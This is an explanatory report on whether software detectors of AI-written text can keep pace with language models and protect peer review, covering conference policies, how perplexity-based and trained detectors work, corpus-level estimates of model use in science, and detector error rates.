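# Can detection of AI-written papers keep pace with generation, and can it protect peer review?

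## What counts as an AI-written paper, and what is a detector asked to decide?

In peer review, independent experts judge research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write much or all of a research paper. Some journals and conferences have responded by screening submissions with *detectors*, software that estimates from a text alone whether a language model wrote it. Two questions about this practice are in dispute. The first is whether detectors can stay accurate as models improve and writers learn to evade them. The second is how far even accurate detection would protect peer review from a flood of papers that take almost no effort to write.

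### The path of a paper

Much of the debate over detectors has been in machine learning, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest, and its process is fairly typical. For the 2027 meeting, authors had to submit an abstract by 11 September 2026 and the full paper, with at most nine pages of main text, five days later. Reviewers use the abstracts to bid for papers they want to review. Reviewing is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names during the process.

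Editors or chairs reject some papers before they reach a reviewer, which is called desk rejection. At ICLR, exceeding the page limit or revealing the authors' identity is enough for desk rejection. Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, lists further grounds from his work as an editor of TACL, a computational linguistics journal: a topic outside the journal's scope, references that do not exist, prose that an editor cannot follow after 10 to 15 minutes, and content too weak to have a realistic chance of acceptance. In some months TACL desk-rejects two-thirds of its submissions. Reiter was dubious about the practice at first because some of his own papers had been unfairly desk-rejected, but the rising number of submissions changed his mind.

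The remaining papers go to reviewers, about four per paper at ICLR. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that nearly all reviewers are unpaid and many are graduate students, postdocs or junior professors. ICLR also requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers. Researchers who review under such rules are called reciprocal reviewers. Authors then respond to the reviews and may revise the paper, and the reviewers discuss it. An *area chair*, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, recommends a decision. ICLR expects that recommendation to rest on the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and the area chair's own assessment, so scores alone do not decide the outcome. Journals follow much the same steps without the fixed calendar, with an action editor in place of the area chair.

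ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions. The chairs desk-rejected 779, authors withdrew 5,042, and 13,763 received a decision. (These three figures exceed the total by 59, probably because ICLR counted some papers twice.) The 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of valid submissions, the acceptance rate ICLR reports, and about 39% of the papers that received a decision.

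A year earlier the conference had received 11,603 submissions, according to ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026). Submissions therefore rose by 68% while the pool of reviewers grew by 18%. ICLR doubled its area chairs to 1,634, but each still had about a dozen papers. Language models are only part of the cause. The chairs of ICLR's 2027 meeting note that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could play a serious part in it.

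### From proofreading to full generation

Authors use models to very different degrees. In the lightest use, a model corrects spelling and grammar or polishes sentences that a person wrote. With heavier use, it reorganises paragraphs while keeping the author's ideas, or goes further and drafts the text from a human plan, which may be a page of notes or a single sentence. In the heaviest use, it produces the whole paper, including the research.

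An *AI-assisted paper* is one that people drafted and a model then corrected, polished, translated or partly rewrote. An *AI-written paper* is one whose text came mostly from a language model, whoever had the ideas. The border between them is blurred, but it lies roughly between restructuring existing text and drafting new text. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) created an example just past that border in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They had models extract the key points from human-written peer reviews and expand them into new reviews. The extracted points averaged 163 words per review and the new reviews averaged 679, so most of the wording, and presumably some of the content, was the model's.

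AI systems already generate complete papers in bulk. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes a system that produced 166 complete papers on 67 topics in AI and machine learning, along with their code and logs.

Venues draw the permitted line in different places. The contrast is sharp between ICLR, whose rules appear in ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, and the 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), another of the field's largest conferences. (A position paper argues for a view, where an ordinary paper reports results.)

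| What the model does | NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | ICLR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofreads | Allowed | Allowed, disclosure recommended |
| Polishes sentences | Allowed if light, borderline if heavy | Allowed, disclosure recommended |
| Restructures the text | Borderline | Allowed, disclosure recommended |
| Drafts from a human plan | Barred | Allowed, disclosure recommended |
| Generates everything, research included | Barred, because of the writing | Disclosure required for hypotheses, methods, proofs and interpretation |

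The NeurIPS track allowed AI tools in the research behind a paper but required people to write the text. ICLR is most concerned with disclosure when a model contributed to the research itself, and less concerned with drafting. Translation is a borderline case for the NeurIPS track, and ICLR requires authors to disclose it.

The line is no more settled outside machine learning. The STM Association, a trade body for academic publishers, sorted the uses of AI in manuscripts into nine classes in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). It put language refinement, translation and drafting in separate classes and left each publisher to decide which to permit. Agents4Science, the *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*, was at the opposite extreme from the NeurIPS track and required AI authorship. Its organisers wanted an AI agent as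 sole first author, doing the coding, figures and writing, with humans as advisers.

### Words, thinking and soundness

Arguments about AI-written papers often confuse three questions: whether a model produced the words, whether people did the thinking, and whether the paper is sound. Any combination of answers is possible. A doctoral student may run experiments for a year and then have a model turn her notes into prose. Someone else may take a hypothesis and an analysis from a model and write the paper themselves. A paper with no machine-generated text can rest on invented data. The STM Association has a separate category for AI-generated data or images that authors present as real results, and these can appear in a paper written entirely by people.

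A detector estimates only who produced the words. It works from the finished text alone, inferring, as Wang and colleagues put it, a writing process that nobody observed. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested how much a detector's score can reveal about that process. For 642 published abstracts, they had a model either rework the abstract or write a new one from the body of the article. Commercial detectors often flagged both kinds of text, although the model had done quite different work in each case. Karr and colleagues conclude that the scores pick up traces of a model in the wording but cannot show how much of the ideas, analysis or effort belongs to the author.

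The chairs of the NeurIPS track make a reasonable case that the words still matter. When a model has visibly written most of a paper, readers cannot know whether the authors checked every line or whether the ideas are theirs, and reviewers have to find out. This burden on reviewers gives a venue grounds to refuse such papers without showing that any one of them is wrong. The chairs concede, though, that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who use it irresponsibly.

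Judging soundness is the reviewers' job. The ICLR chairs say reviewers judge correctness, meaning whether convincing evidence accompanies the main claims, and significance, which is a matter of a research community's taste. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) asks in its *Acceptance Criteria* whether evidence supports the claims and whether human readers in its audience would be interested and able to follow. Neither set of criteria depends on who wrote the paper. TMLR does predict that a paper generated entirely by current AI systems is unlikely to be clear enough to pass. Reiter has seen the same problem in such papers, where the individual sentences are often fine but the paragraphs do not connect. A venue can reject a paper for being unclear without deciding who wrote it.

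### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the detector flags a text as machine-written. Pangram, the commercial detector that the NeurIPS track used, divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words by default and flags each passage that scores above 0.75. The paper's overall score is the share of its passages that Pangram flags, so the chairs had to set a second threshold for whole papers.

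Suppose a model wrote 20 of 100 submissions and people wrote the other 80. The *base rate*, the true share of machine-written papers, is 20%. If a detector flags 18 of the 20 machine-written papers and 4 of the 80 human ones, it misses 2 out of 20, a *false negative rate* of 10%, and wrongly flags 4 out of 80, a *false positive rate* of 5%. Raising the threshold for flagging a paper would reduce false positives but increase false negatives. The detector might then flag only 1 human paper but miss 6 machine-written ones.

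The chairs of a real conference would see only that 22 of 100 papers were flagged, a *flag rate* of 22%. They could not tell the 4 mistakes from the 18 hits. The share of flags that are mistaken depends heavily on the base rate, which they would not know either. Researchers therefore count false positives on texts from before ChatGPT, which people must have written.

Many published statistics about AI in science are flag rates, the share of texts that a detector flagged. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported that a scan of ICLR 2026 by Pangram's makers found that 21% of the reviews were fully AI-generated and 9% of the submitted papers had more than half AI content. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes reviews that people wrote with some help from AI.

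A detector's error rate also depends on whether the venue allows partial help from a chatbot. Suppose the 4 human papers flagged in the example had all been polished by a chatbot. They would be false accusations at a venue that allows polishing but correct catches at one that bans language models outright, so the same detector would look much better at the second venue. Karr and colleagues face the same problem with their lightly reworked abstracts, where the share flagged measures either the detector's success or the risk to honest authors, depending on the rule in force.

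Rules that allow polishing are harder to enforce, because the detector must then distinguish text a model polished from text a model wrote. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on peer reviews and found none accurate enough for the purpose. They also note that NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews, so a false positive rate of only 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations.

### A gate, a weak signal, or different rules

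The strictest way to use a detector is to reject papers based on its scores. In 2026, the NeurIPS track desk-rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, mainly on Pangram's scores. Its chairs argued that authors' declarations were no longer enough, that they had set the thresholds conservatively, and that authors who rely on AI should keep records of how they used it. Detectors used this way must keep pace with every new model, because each error affects a particular author.

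Others treat a score as one weak signal among several. Reiter calls it bad practice to reject a paper purely on a detector's output, and TACL checks every suspected case by hand. Karr and colleagues would pair any flag with drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation. Similarly, ICLR ran two detectors over all its reviews in 2026, told area chairs which ones both had marked as entirely machine-generated, and left the judgement to them. It also sent papers flagged as largely machine-written to area chairs, and reserved desk rejection for faults that people could confirm, such as references to nonexistent publications. This approach tolerates an imperfect detector but requires human labour, which venues are short of.

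A third camp would rather change the rules of submission. For 2027, ICLR capped every author at 20 papers and allows newcomers only one paper without a co-author who is qualified to review. The chairs argue that expert attention is the scarce resource and that AI systems now let people produce "paper-shaped objects" without understanding the claims in them. Wang and colleagues observe that such limits can ease the load on reviewers without anyone having to determine whether a model wrote a submission. The ICLR chairs acknowledge that the new rules may also constrain established researchers arriving from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers, and that they give qualified reviewers a reason to accept authorship of work they did not do.

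## How do detectors tell machine-written text from human text?

Software that judges a single document usually works in one of two ways. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Others are classifiers, programs that learned to separate human from machine text by training on many examples of both. Researchers who want to know how much machine-written text a whole field publishes use different methods, which give a percentage for the collection without naming any paper. (A model's developer could also hide a statistical watermark in everything the model writes, but that requires the developer's cooperation.)

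### How surprising are the words?

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection, a text begins with "President", and the model gives "Joe" a 37% probability of being the next word, "Biden" 24% and "Donald" 11%. Anyone with access to the model can run the same calculation on someone else's text to find the probability the model gives to each word in it.

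Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. The product is tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead, and the sum is the *log-likelihood*. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ:

log-likelihood = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. In the example "Joe" would add −0.99 to the sum and "Donald" −2.21, so unlikely words pull it down. Long texts also have lower sums than short ones, and *perplexity* corrects for this by averaging over the words:

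perplexity = exp(−log-likelihood / n)

A perplexity of 4 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words.

Training a language model consists largely of lowering its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, on text that people wrote. A model's own output therefore tends to have lower perplexity than human writing. The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. The first version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, combined perplexity with "burstiness", the variation of perplexity along the text, according to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024).

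Raw perplexity fails in some predictable cases. Emi and Spero mention the Declaration of Independence, which appears so often in training data that language models predict it very easily. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, describe the opposite failure, which they call the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The passage had a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine texts, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together and a detector doesn't see the prompt that explains the combination. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, found the direction of the perplexity signal "counter-intuitive" for modern language models, which undermines the rule that low perplexity points to a machine.

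### Comparing a text with its alternatives

The better detectors of this type use a comparison instead of the raw score. DetectGPT, from 2023, made about a hundred slightly altered copies of a text and compared the original's log-likelihood with the average for the copies. Altering machine-written text tends to make it less likely, because its words were already likely ones, while altering human text can make it more or less likely. The method was slow because the model had to score every copy.

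Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, did away with the copies. Their detector leaves the text as it is and considers, at each position, which other words the model might have put there. One pass of the model supplies all the probabilities. On the same test passages DetectGPT needed about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT about 4 minutes. The score, which they call conditional probability curvature, is

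curvature = (log-likelihood of the text − mean log-likelihood of the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three candidate words at every position in a 100-word text. A text that uses the likeliest candidate 50 times, the second 30 times and the third 20 times has a curvature of 0. A text that favours the likeliest candidate, with counts of 65, 24 and 11, has a curvature of about 3.1. In Bao and colleagues' tests, human passages clustered around 0 and machine passages around 3. They attribute the difference to the model reproducing the collective habits of the many people whose writing it trained on, which an individual with something particular to say follows less closely.

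The comparison works best with the model that wrote the text, but a conference rarely knows which model that was. Bao and colleagues also tested the method with substitute models, assuming that models trained on vast amounts of human text have much in common. The method still worked, though less well on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Hans and colleagues built Binoculars to deal with the capybara problem. It uses two closely related models. The first measures the log-perplexity of the text. The second predicts the next word at every position, and the first measures how surprising those predictions are on average. This second quantity, the cross-perplexity, is an estimate of how surprising a machine's words would be in the same context. The Binoculars score is the ratio of the two:

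Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity

The first model should give human words a lower probability than it gives its sibling's predictions, so human texts get high scores and machine texts low ones. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well under the threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly flagged it as machine-written. The first model gave the passage's words low probabilities, but it gave the sibling's predictions in the same places even lower ones.

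Neither method needs training examples from the model whose text it detects. A more recent detector, *AdaDetectGPT*, adds a function learned from training data to the likelihood score, which places it between these methods and the trained classifiers.

### Learning from pairs and from mistakes

Developers train a classifier by collecting texts of known origin and adjusting a neural network until its outputs match the labels. They do not need a theory of how machine text differs from human text. What the network learns depends on the examples. If the human texts were all long research papers and the machine texts all short essays, it could do very well by recognising length and subject.

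The makers of Pangram avoid this with what they call mirror prompts. Emi and Spero started from about 28 million human texts, all from 2021 or earlier, including 3 million scientific papers. They had a language model write counterparts to human texts in the training set, on the same topic and at about the same length. For an essay, they asked the model for a good title and then for an essay under that title. They also removed openings such as "Sure! Here is an essay", because the classifier would otherwise have learned to rely almost entirely on them.

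Performance levelled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of writing, because most texts are easy to classify and teach the network nothing new. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained classifier over the rest of their human texts and collected those it wrongly flagged. They generated a mirror of each, added both to the training set and trained again, repeating the cycle until the classifier stopped improving. Each round concentrates the training on the human writing that looks most like a machine's. By their own measurements, this lowered the false positive rate on held-out texts from 2.29% to 0.02% overall, and from 1.54% to 0.04% on scientific papers.

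GPTZero has also become a trained classifier. In *GPTZero* (2026), its developers, Adam, Cui and colleagues, report that openly available detectors such as Binoculars do very poorly on scientific abstracts. They attribute this to the older language models those detectors use to calculate probabilities. GPTZero sorts texts into human, AI and mixed. The mixed category removes an ambiguity in two-category detectors, where a score of 50% can mean either that a model almost certainly wrote half the text or that there is a 50% chance it wrote all of it.

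GPTZero also has finer categories under its main headings. It puts human text that a model has polished under "AI", along with text that a model wrote outright. Chairs at venues that permit polishing would therefore have to look at the finer label to tell an AI-assisted paper from an AI-written one.

A research paper is often too long for these networks to process at once, so GPTZero splits it into consecutive windows, scores each one and combines the scores, for instance by taking their average or maximum. A final adjustment then reduces false positives. Pangram's score for a paper is the share of passages it flags, so 40% means that it flagged two passages in five, not that the paper is 40% likely to be AI-written. The length of the passages can change the result. Before scanning the ICLR 2026 submissions, Pangram extracted the main text from each PDF and removed the formatting, which can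 by itself resemble a chatbot's (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). The scan classified 61% of the papers as mostly human-written.

### Grading the amount of editing

Splitting a paper into pieces makes sense if a person wrote some passages and a model wrote others, but much less sense if a model paraphrased a paragraph that a person wrote. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) point out in *EditLens* that every sentence of such a paragraph combines the person's ideas with the model's wording, so there is no boundary for a detector to find.

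EditLens estimates how much a model has changed a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. To train it, Thai and colleagues had models edit human texts using 303 instructions, which ranged from fixing mistakes to making a passage more descriptive. They used two measures of how much each edited version differed from its original. One converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and takes the distance between them. The other counts the phrases in the edited version that have a close match in the original. They trained EditLens to predict the size of the change from the edited version alone, since a journal or conference would not have the author's draft.

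To check the measures, three people with long experience of machine prose compared 100 pairs of edited texts and picked the more heavily edited one in each. With either measure added as a fourth judge, agreement was moderate, at about 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. EditLens clearly improved on older classifiers in measuring how much a model had polished a text. Its scores rose with the amount of polishing, while an earlier version of Pangram gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. Saha and colleagues note that the company now sells EditLens as Pangram 3.0.

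An EditLens score is an inference, because the software never sees the original draft. A person whose natural prose resembles a chatbot's revision would presumably get a high score too. The published training set consisted of product and business reviews, stories, educational web pages and news, with no category for research papers.

Someone also has to decide where on the scale editing becomes generation. For one version of EditLens, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) counts scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, and the rest as edited. A single score doesn't show how the editing is spread through a text. *MixDetect* (2026) scores individual words, then measures the scope and intensity of the editing separately. Their product, the overall amount of editing, agrees closely with EditLens. If a model rewrote a fifth of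 one paper almost completely and lightly retouched nearly all of another, the two could have the same overall score, although many journal editors would treat them very differently.

### Estimating the share in a whole collection

Some words are much more common in text that a model has edited. In the tests reported in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint*, "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was about 21 times as frequent. One such word doesn't prove that a model edited a particular paper, since plenty of people write "notably". But the word's frequency across thousands of papers gives a rough estimate of how much of the text a model has edited.

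The mixture method makes this exact. People use a given word at one rate and models at another. In a collection that contains both kinds of sentence, the overall rate lies somewhere between the two. If α is the share of machine sentences, then

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × machine frequency

and solving for α gives

α = (observed frequency − human frequency) / (machine frequency − human frequency)

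Suppose, with invented figures, that "notably" appears in 10 of every 10,000 sentences written before ChatGPT, 210 of every 10,000 sentences produced by a model, and 50 of every 10,000 sentences in this year's papers. Then α = (50 − 10) / (210 − 10) = 0.2, so models produced 20% of the sentences in this year's papers.

The same figures show why such an estimate can be accurate when a judgment about a single text is not. A model wrote 2,000 of the 10,000 sentences, but only 42 of those contain "notably", as do 8 of the human sentences. Using the word to flag individual sentences would miss 98% of the model's sentences, and about one in six flagged sentences would be human. An abstract of eight sentences would usually not contain "notably" at all, whether a person or a model wrote it. The estimate of 20% is still correct because it depends only on the totals, and chance variation largely evens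 out over a large sample. With 30,000 sentences, chance would typically shift the estimate by about two percentage points, and using many words at once would narrow that margin.

A detector's flag rate can be corrected in the same way. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 22 of 100 submissions, with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. The true share is then (22 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 20%. Chairs who knew both error rates could work out how many papers were machine-written, but not which 4 of the 22 flagged papers were written by people.

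Saha and colleagues ran into this problem with real peer reviews. They measured how closely each review resembled reviews that models had written of the same paper. Scores differed between groups of reviews with different amounts of AI help, but they overlapped so much that many human reviews polished with AI were indistinguishable from fully generated ones.

### How much scientific writing involves a model?

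*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced the mixture method and, according to Saha and colleagues, used it to estimate that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then applied the method to 1,121,912 preprints and journal articles from January 2020 to September 2024. They took the human word frequencies from 2020 papers and had a language model produce the machine text for comparison. Their α is the share of sentences that a model changed substantially, beyond spelling and grammar corrections.

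The method's estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the truth in tests on papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, mixed with known amounts of machine text, from none up to 25%. For November 2022, when the true figure should have been close to zero, the method gave between 2.4% and 3.4% in the four groups of papers with a reported baseline. An estimate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence of machine text.

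The table gives the study's estimates for abstracts in September 2024. The figures for statistics, biology and physics come from the United Nations University's *Adoption and Detection Overview*, which summarizes the study.

| Papers | Share of abstract sentences substantially modified by a model |
| --- | --- |
| Computer science | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 18.0% |
| Statistics | 12.9% |
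| Biology preprints | 10.3% |
| Physics | 9.8% |
| Nature and 14 related journals | 8.9% |
| Mathematics | 7.7% |

In computer science, the estimate was slightly higher for first authors who had posted three or more preprints in the previous year (22.9%) than for those who had posted fewer (20.0%). It was also higher for papers that closely resembled another paper (23.0%) than for the rest (18.7%). Liang and colleagues suggest that competition in crowded, fast-moving areas may push people to write faster, though they cannot establish the cause from their data.

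The mixture method needs a sample of machine text, so its users have to guess which models and prompts authors use. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2024) describes a method that needs no such sample. It is based on Covid studies that counted excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number predicted from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues took more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and compared each word's use after ChatGPT's release with the use predicted from earlier years.

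In the "notably" example, earlier years predict 10 uses and the papers contain 50, so a model presumably accounts for at least 40 sentences in 10,000. That minimum is very low because most machine-written sentences do not contain the word. Counting every abstract that contains any of a set of marker words, such as "delves", "showcasing" and "underscores", gives a much higher minimum. Scimex's *AI Chatbots might be helping to write more than 1 in 10*, a summary of the published study, puts the estimate at 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. The share was about one in five in some fields, such as bioinformatics, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The extent to which artificial intelligence is used in biomedical research articles* (2025).

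Newer estimates are far higher. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth et al., 2026) examined the full texts of open-access biomedical papers and concluded that 89% had excess model-associated vocabulary by the end of 2025. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) based the estimate in its title on a collection of 408,590 papers that runs to July 2025.

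Part of the jump from 13.5% to 89% must be real growth, but the two figures also measure different things. A full paper has far more room for marker words than an abstract, and it can count towards the 89% even if a model was used only on its discussion section. Liang and colleagues count sentences, so their figure could be below half even in a field where most papers show signs of model use. Most of the 89% are presumably AI-assisted rather than mostly AI-written. Pangram's scan of ICLR 2026, where only 9% of submissions had more than half AI content, is consistent with this, although it covered a different field.

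Large samples reduce chance errors but not systematic ones. If people start to use "notably" more often because they keep reading it in machine prose, the estimate of α will be too high. A larger worry is that the marker words are becoming less common. Pesquisa FAPESP describes a study by Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta in which machine markers such as "advancement" declined from late 2024, possibly because authors had begun telling chatbots to avoid them. The astronomy study also found a decline, and it criticises the assumption in earlier work that model assistance always raises the frequency of these words by the same factor. Under that assumption, a researcher cannot distinguish a change in how many papers involve a model from a change in how easy the model's prose is to recognise. In the "notably" example, suppose models used the word in 110 sentences per 10,000 instead of 210, and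 still wrote 20% of the text. The observed frequency would fall from 50 to 30, and the old formula would put the machine share at 10%.

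## How often are detectors wrong on scholarly writing?

The best commercial detectors now make very few errors on writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, where any flag must be a mistake. They do much worse on text that a person wrote and a model then edited. They miss anywhere from almost none to most of the machine-written text, depending on the model and how people used it.

### Papers that people wrote alone

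Karr and colleagues collected 642 abstracts, 306 of them from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of these 306. Their false positive rates could still be above zero, since a detector that wrongly flags 1% of abstracts would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 306.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports a larger test, in which Pangram checked 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Pangram labelled 4,999 fully human-written and one fully AI-generated, a false positive rate of 0.02%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%. At a conference with 20,000 submissions, all written by people, this would mean about 4 wrongful flags, or 22 at the upper limit.

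Other audits found similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors on passages of about 500 words by established writers, including 165 passages from scientific papers older than ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 165 as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged one. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) had earlier found that only Pangram could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing much machine text. Its 1,992 passages came from six everyday genres, such as news, novels and résumés, and included no scholarly writing.

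Pangram advertises a much lower rate of 0.004% for academic essays, or one in 25,000, in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. The PNAS result is compatible with that figure, but 5,000 abstracts are too few to confirm it.

These tests may overstate the detectors' accuracy for two reasons. First, Saha and colleagues point out that the old peer reviews in their test are public, so Pangram and GPTZero may have trained on them. The same could be true of published abstracts. Second, the tests use short, clean passages, while a conference screens whole papers as PDFs. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts reference sections outside the detector's scope and warns of errors when software extracts text from a PDF. A venue that submits the full file, including the bibliography, is therefore using the detector in a way its makers advise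 against.

Free alternatives flag human writing far more often. BFI, a University of Chicago institute, reports in a brief on Jabarian and Imas's study that an open-source classifier flagged 30% to 78% of human passages, depending on the setting. Karr and colleagues also tried a detector based on GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model. It flagged 46.7% of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. An editor who asks a chatbot whether a paper looks machine-written should probably expect a similar rate of false positives.

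### Authors writing in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias in detectors dates from 2023. Seven widely used detectors, taken together, misclassified more than half of a set of TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study, explains that essays with a limited vocabulary have low perplexity, which several detectors treated as a sign of machine writing. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

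Later results are less uniform. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection, responded that its detector had a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts of fewer than 300 words. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found the opposite pattern in Czech, where non-native speakers' essays were less predictable on average than native speakers' essays.

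The largest study of academic manuscripts covers only free detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses 135,389 documents by second-language authors, each before and after editing by a native speaker. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three researchers works. To measure false positives, they used the documents from 2018 to 2022. Four detectors that use simple measures of word predictability each flagged at least 99.8% of the unedited manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%, and Binoculars flagged almost none.

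Human editing also raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Author and content were the same in both versions, so these detectors must be responding to style. But the study included no native-speaking authors, so it cannot show that the detectors wrongly flag second-language writers more often than others. Park and colleagues also used every detector at its default setting, so a false positive rate close to 100% may be due as much to a badly chosen threshold as to the writers.

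There is little direct evidence on whether the detectors that venues buy are biased against non-native English writers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that Pangram 3.3, from May 2026, has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions, but doesn't give the rate. Karr and colleagues did not compare authors by first language. The PNAS result offers some reassurance, because many of the journal's authors presumably write in a second language, and one flag in 5,000 makes a large bias against them unlikely. But published PNAS abstracts have been edited, so the result may not apply to unedited writing such as a doctoral student's first submission.

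The help that second-language authors use probably puts them at greater risk of being flagged. Someone who writes a paper in Korean and has a model translate it will submit English sentences written by the model, even if every idea and every Korean sentence is their own. Pangram 4.1's documentation puts AI translations out of scope, so its makers offer no assurance about what the score means for such a paper.

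### Machine-written text that gets through

A detector's false positive rate means little without the share of machine text it catches, because a detector that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured both for 18 open-source detectors in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*. They took peer reviews that people wrote for ICLR and NeurIPS before ChatGPT and had language models review the same papers, giving each model the conference's reviewing guidelines and the human reviewer's decision. They then set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag a fixed share of human reviews, such as 1%, and counted the machine reviews it caught.

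Binoculars did best, but it still missed more than half of the reviews written by GPT-4o at the 1% setting. No other detector caught more than about 19% of any commercial model's reviews.

Yu and colleagues also built Anchor, a detector that uses the paper under review, which a conference always has. Anchor has several language models each write a review of the paper, because the conference does not know which model a reviewer might have used. It then measures how close each of these reviews is in meaning to the suspect one, with the same kind of numerical comparison that Thai and colleagues used to train EditLens, and flags the suspect review if any of them is closer than a threshold.

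| Reviews written by | Binoculars, 1% of human reviews flagged | Anchor, 1% | Binoculars, 0.1% | Anchor, 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 88.8% | 17.1% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.5% | 86.5% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0% | 81.8% | 43.5% | 59.6% |

(The percentages in the column headings are targets. The rates on the test reviews came out slightly higher in some cases.)

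Anchor's advantage was large for GPT-4o and small or absent for Gemini. At the stricter setting, it still missed more than a third of all machine-written reviews. The method also has no obvious counterpart for screening submissions. A model can be asked to review the same paper again, but nobody has the document that a new submission started from.

Saha and colleagues' similarity test, which used newer models and 45 reference reviews per paper, wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of purely human reviews, depending on how they measured similarity. That error rate is too high for a conference to act on the test's flags.

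Commercial detectors catch far more. Saha and colleagues assembled about 50,000 reviews by taking 3,499 that people wrote between 2013 and 2017 and using models to produce versions with different amounts of AI help. When recent models generated reviews from the paper and some instructions, Pangram labelled 98.3% of them as AI and GPTZero 95.8%. Pangram flagged no human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. The best open-source detector in the test, Fast-DetectGPT, caught about 70% of the generated reviews.

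Abstracts and other scientific prose seem harder for detectors to identify as AI-written. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, 23 models condensed PNAS abstracts into key points and expanded them again. The share of the resulting abstracts that Pangram labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Epoch AI found that Pangram caught all 99 scientific passages that models wrote from a short request, and GPTZero caught 98. When the models imitated the style of a particular scientist, Pangram missed 25% and GPTZero 24%. For fiction written in imitation of an author, Pangram missed only 1% and GPTZero 2%. Scientific prose is probably easier to imitate because it is formulaic.

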